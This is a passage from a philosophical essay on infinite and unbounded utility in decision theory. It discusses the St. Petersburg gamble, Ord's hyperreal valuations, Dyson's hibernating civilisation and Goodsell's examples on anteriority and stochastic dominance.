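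To value a gamble, Ord goes through the possible prizes from smallest to largest and adds up each prize multiplied by its probability. For the St. Petersburg gamble, the running total rises by 1 at each of the prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. A half chance at this gamble is worth exactly half as much.

The sum depends on the order of the terms. If we add one term for each coin toss instead, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω, which is infinitely larger. Ordering the terms by prize size is a reasonable convention, but it has trouble with the raised gamble. Here are the two running totals.

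| Prizes counted up to | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Raised gamble | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.875 | 3.875 |

The original gamble has the higher value at every power of two from 4 onwards, because the matching raised prize has not been counted yet. If the powers of two form a large set, the method values the raised gamble slightly below the original, although the raised gamble always pays one more. If they don't, it values the raised gamble higher by almost 1. So the method doesn't settle the easiest of our comparisons.

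Ord recognises that the method handles changes to the prizes badly and suggests adding up the outcomes by probability instead, from the worst to the best. If the sum stops when a probability of 1/ω remains, the raised gamble is better by 1 − 1/ω, as it should be, but the half chance is worth 1/2 less than half the gamble's value. Ord hopes for a version that handles both prizes and probabilities proportionally, but the equation V = 1 + V rules this out unless gambles with the same chances of the same prizes can differ in value. Goodsell's capped values, read as hyperreals, handle all three of our options correctly. The only loss is that doubling the prizes doesn't always double the value.

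Hyperreal values also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. The St. Petersburg gamble is better than an empty stream and worse than the all-good stream, so the axiom requires some mixture of those two to be exactly as good as the gamble. But log₂ ω is smaller than any positive real fraction of ω, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of the all-good stream is better than the gamble, and a zero chance is worse. Ord would either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities. Russell's dictionary-ordered utilities also violate continuity, but each of their numbers is bounded.

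### A stream worth as much as the gamble

Russell and Isaacs argued that no outcome can be exactly as good as the St. Petersburg gamble, even if we allow hyperreal utilities. Ord's theory implies that some outcomes are. A stream that is good only in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a running total after N periods of log₂ N, rounded down, which gives it the same hyperreal value as the gamble. An agent should then be willing to swap the stream for the gamble. But the stream contains infinitely many good periods, and the gamble is certain to give only finitely many, so the agent is certain to regret the swap.

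A real civilisation might produce a stream like this. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could live for ever by hibernating for longer and longer periods between equal stretches of activity. Ord notes that such a future might be worth only about log ω.

One could deny that any sure outcome has a value of this size, but then the theory can't evaluate Dyson's future. Ord would rather give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than all its possible outcomes, and admits that this is a drawback. I think it is a more serious drawback than Ord suggests. The stream is better than the gamble's prize however the coin lands, so treating them as equal violates ordinary state-by-state dominance. Ord elsewhere counts satisfying this principle as a point in favour of hyperreals. Goodsell avoids the problem by considering only outcomes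 with finite utility.

### Adding up welfare across people

Many people want unbounded utility because they think each additional happy life adds the same amount of value. They often support this with principles about individuals. Under one such principle, anteriority, two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing and the same chances of each level of welfare in both. Goodsell proves that anteriority conflicts with stochastic dominance if it doesn't matter which people exist.

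In Goodsell's example, God tosses a coin until the game ends on toss n, then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has already arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ happy Saturnians. You must choose which button will create 2ⁿ happy people on Jupiter.

1. If you choose red, exactly 2ⁿ people come into existence whichever button God presses. There is a 1/2 chance of 2 people, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.
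2. If you choose blue, there is a 1/2 chance of nobody. Otherwise both planets gain 2ⁿ people, which gives a 1/4 chance of 4 people, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.
3. The only difference is that red gives a 1/2 chance of 2 people where blue gives a 1/2 chance of none. If happy lives make the world better, red dominates blue.
4. But each possible person has the same chance of existing either way, so anteriority makes the options equally good.

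The example requires the number of people to be unbounded, but not anyone's welfare. It also weakens Parfit's argument about ancient Egypt, because even if you simply add up happy lives, what someone did on Saturn determines what you should do on Jupiter.

A second example has only two people, Ann and Bob. Under option 1, both receive the same St. Petersburg prize, 2ⁿ. Under option 2, a fair coin decides which of them receives 2ⁿ⁺¹, and the other receives 2. Under both options, each has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on. But their total welfare is 2ⁿ⁺¹ under option 1 and 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 under option 2, so option 2 is always better by 2. Goodsell uses this to show that anteriority can fail even when the population is fixed.

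The same example explains Russell's theorem that stochastic dominance conflicts with full separability, for the case where welfare adds up. If Ann were the only person, replacing her prize under option 1 with her prize under option 2 would make the world neither better nor worse, because her chances are unchanged. By separability, the same is true when Bob exists too. Then replacing Bob's prize in the same way also makes the world neither better nor worse, yet the two changes together raise the total by 2.

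We can weaken anteriority to cover only options with finitely many possible people. Goodsell shows that this version is consistent with the other axioms if each person's welfare is bounded, even though the total is not. These theorems mainly weaken the case against a bound, because someone who prefers unbounded totals can't accept the principles without exceptions. Goodsell quotes Russell's remark that once the principles need such restrictions, the unbounded view no longer looks so bold and systematic. But the theorems don't show that the value of the whole world is bounded, since a bounded function of total welfare generally violates both principles too.

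### What each rule keeps and loses

| Rule | The three options | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance alone (Tarsney) | Ranks all three | Permission to refuse tiny chances of vast prizes | Most comparisons with sure prizes, unless the background is uncertain enough |
| The axioms of *Decision theory unbound* | Ranks all three, and puts each above every sure prize | Completeness, stochastic dominance and the finite sure-thing principle | The countable sure-thing principle, and any way to write down the full ranking |
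| Hyperreal values, adding prizes by size (Ord) | Ranks the half chance below the gamble, but may not rank the raised gamble above it | Distinct infinite values, and strong Pareto for streams | Continuity, independence from the order of terms, and dominance in some cases |
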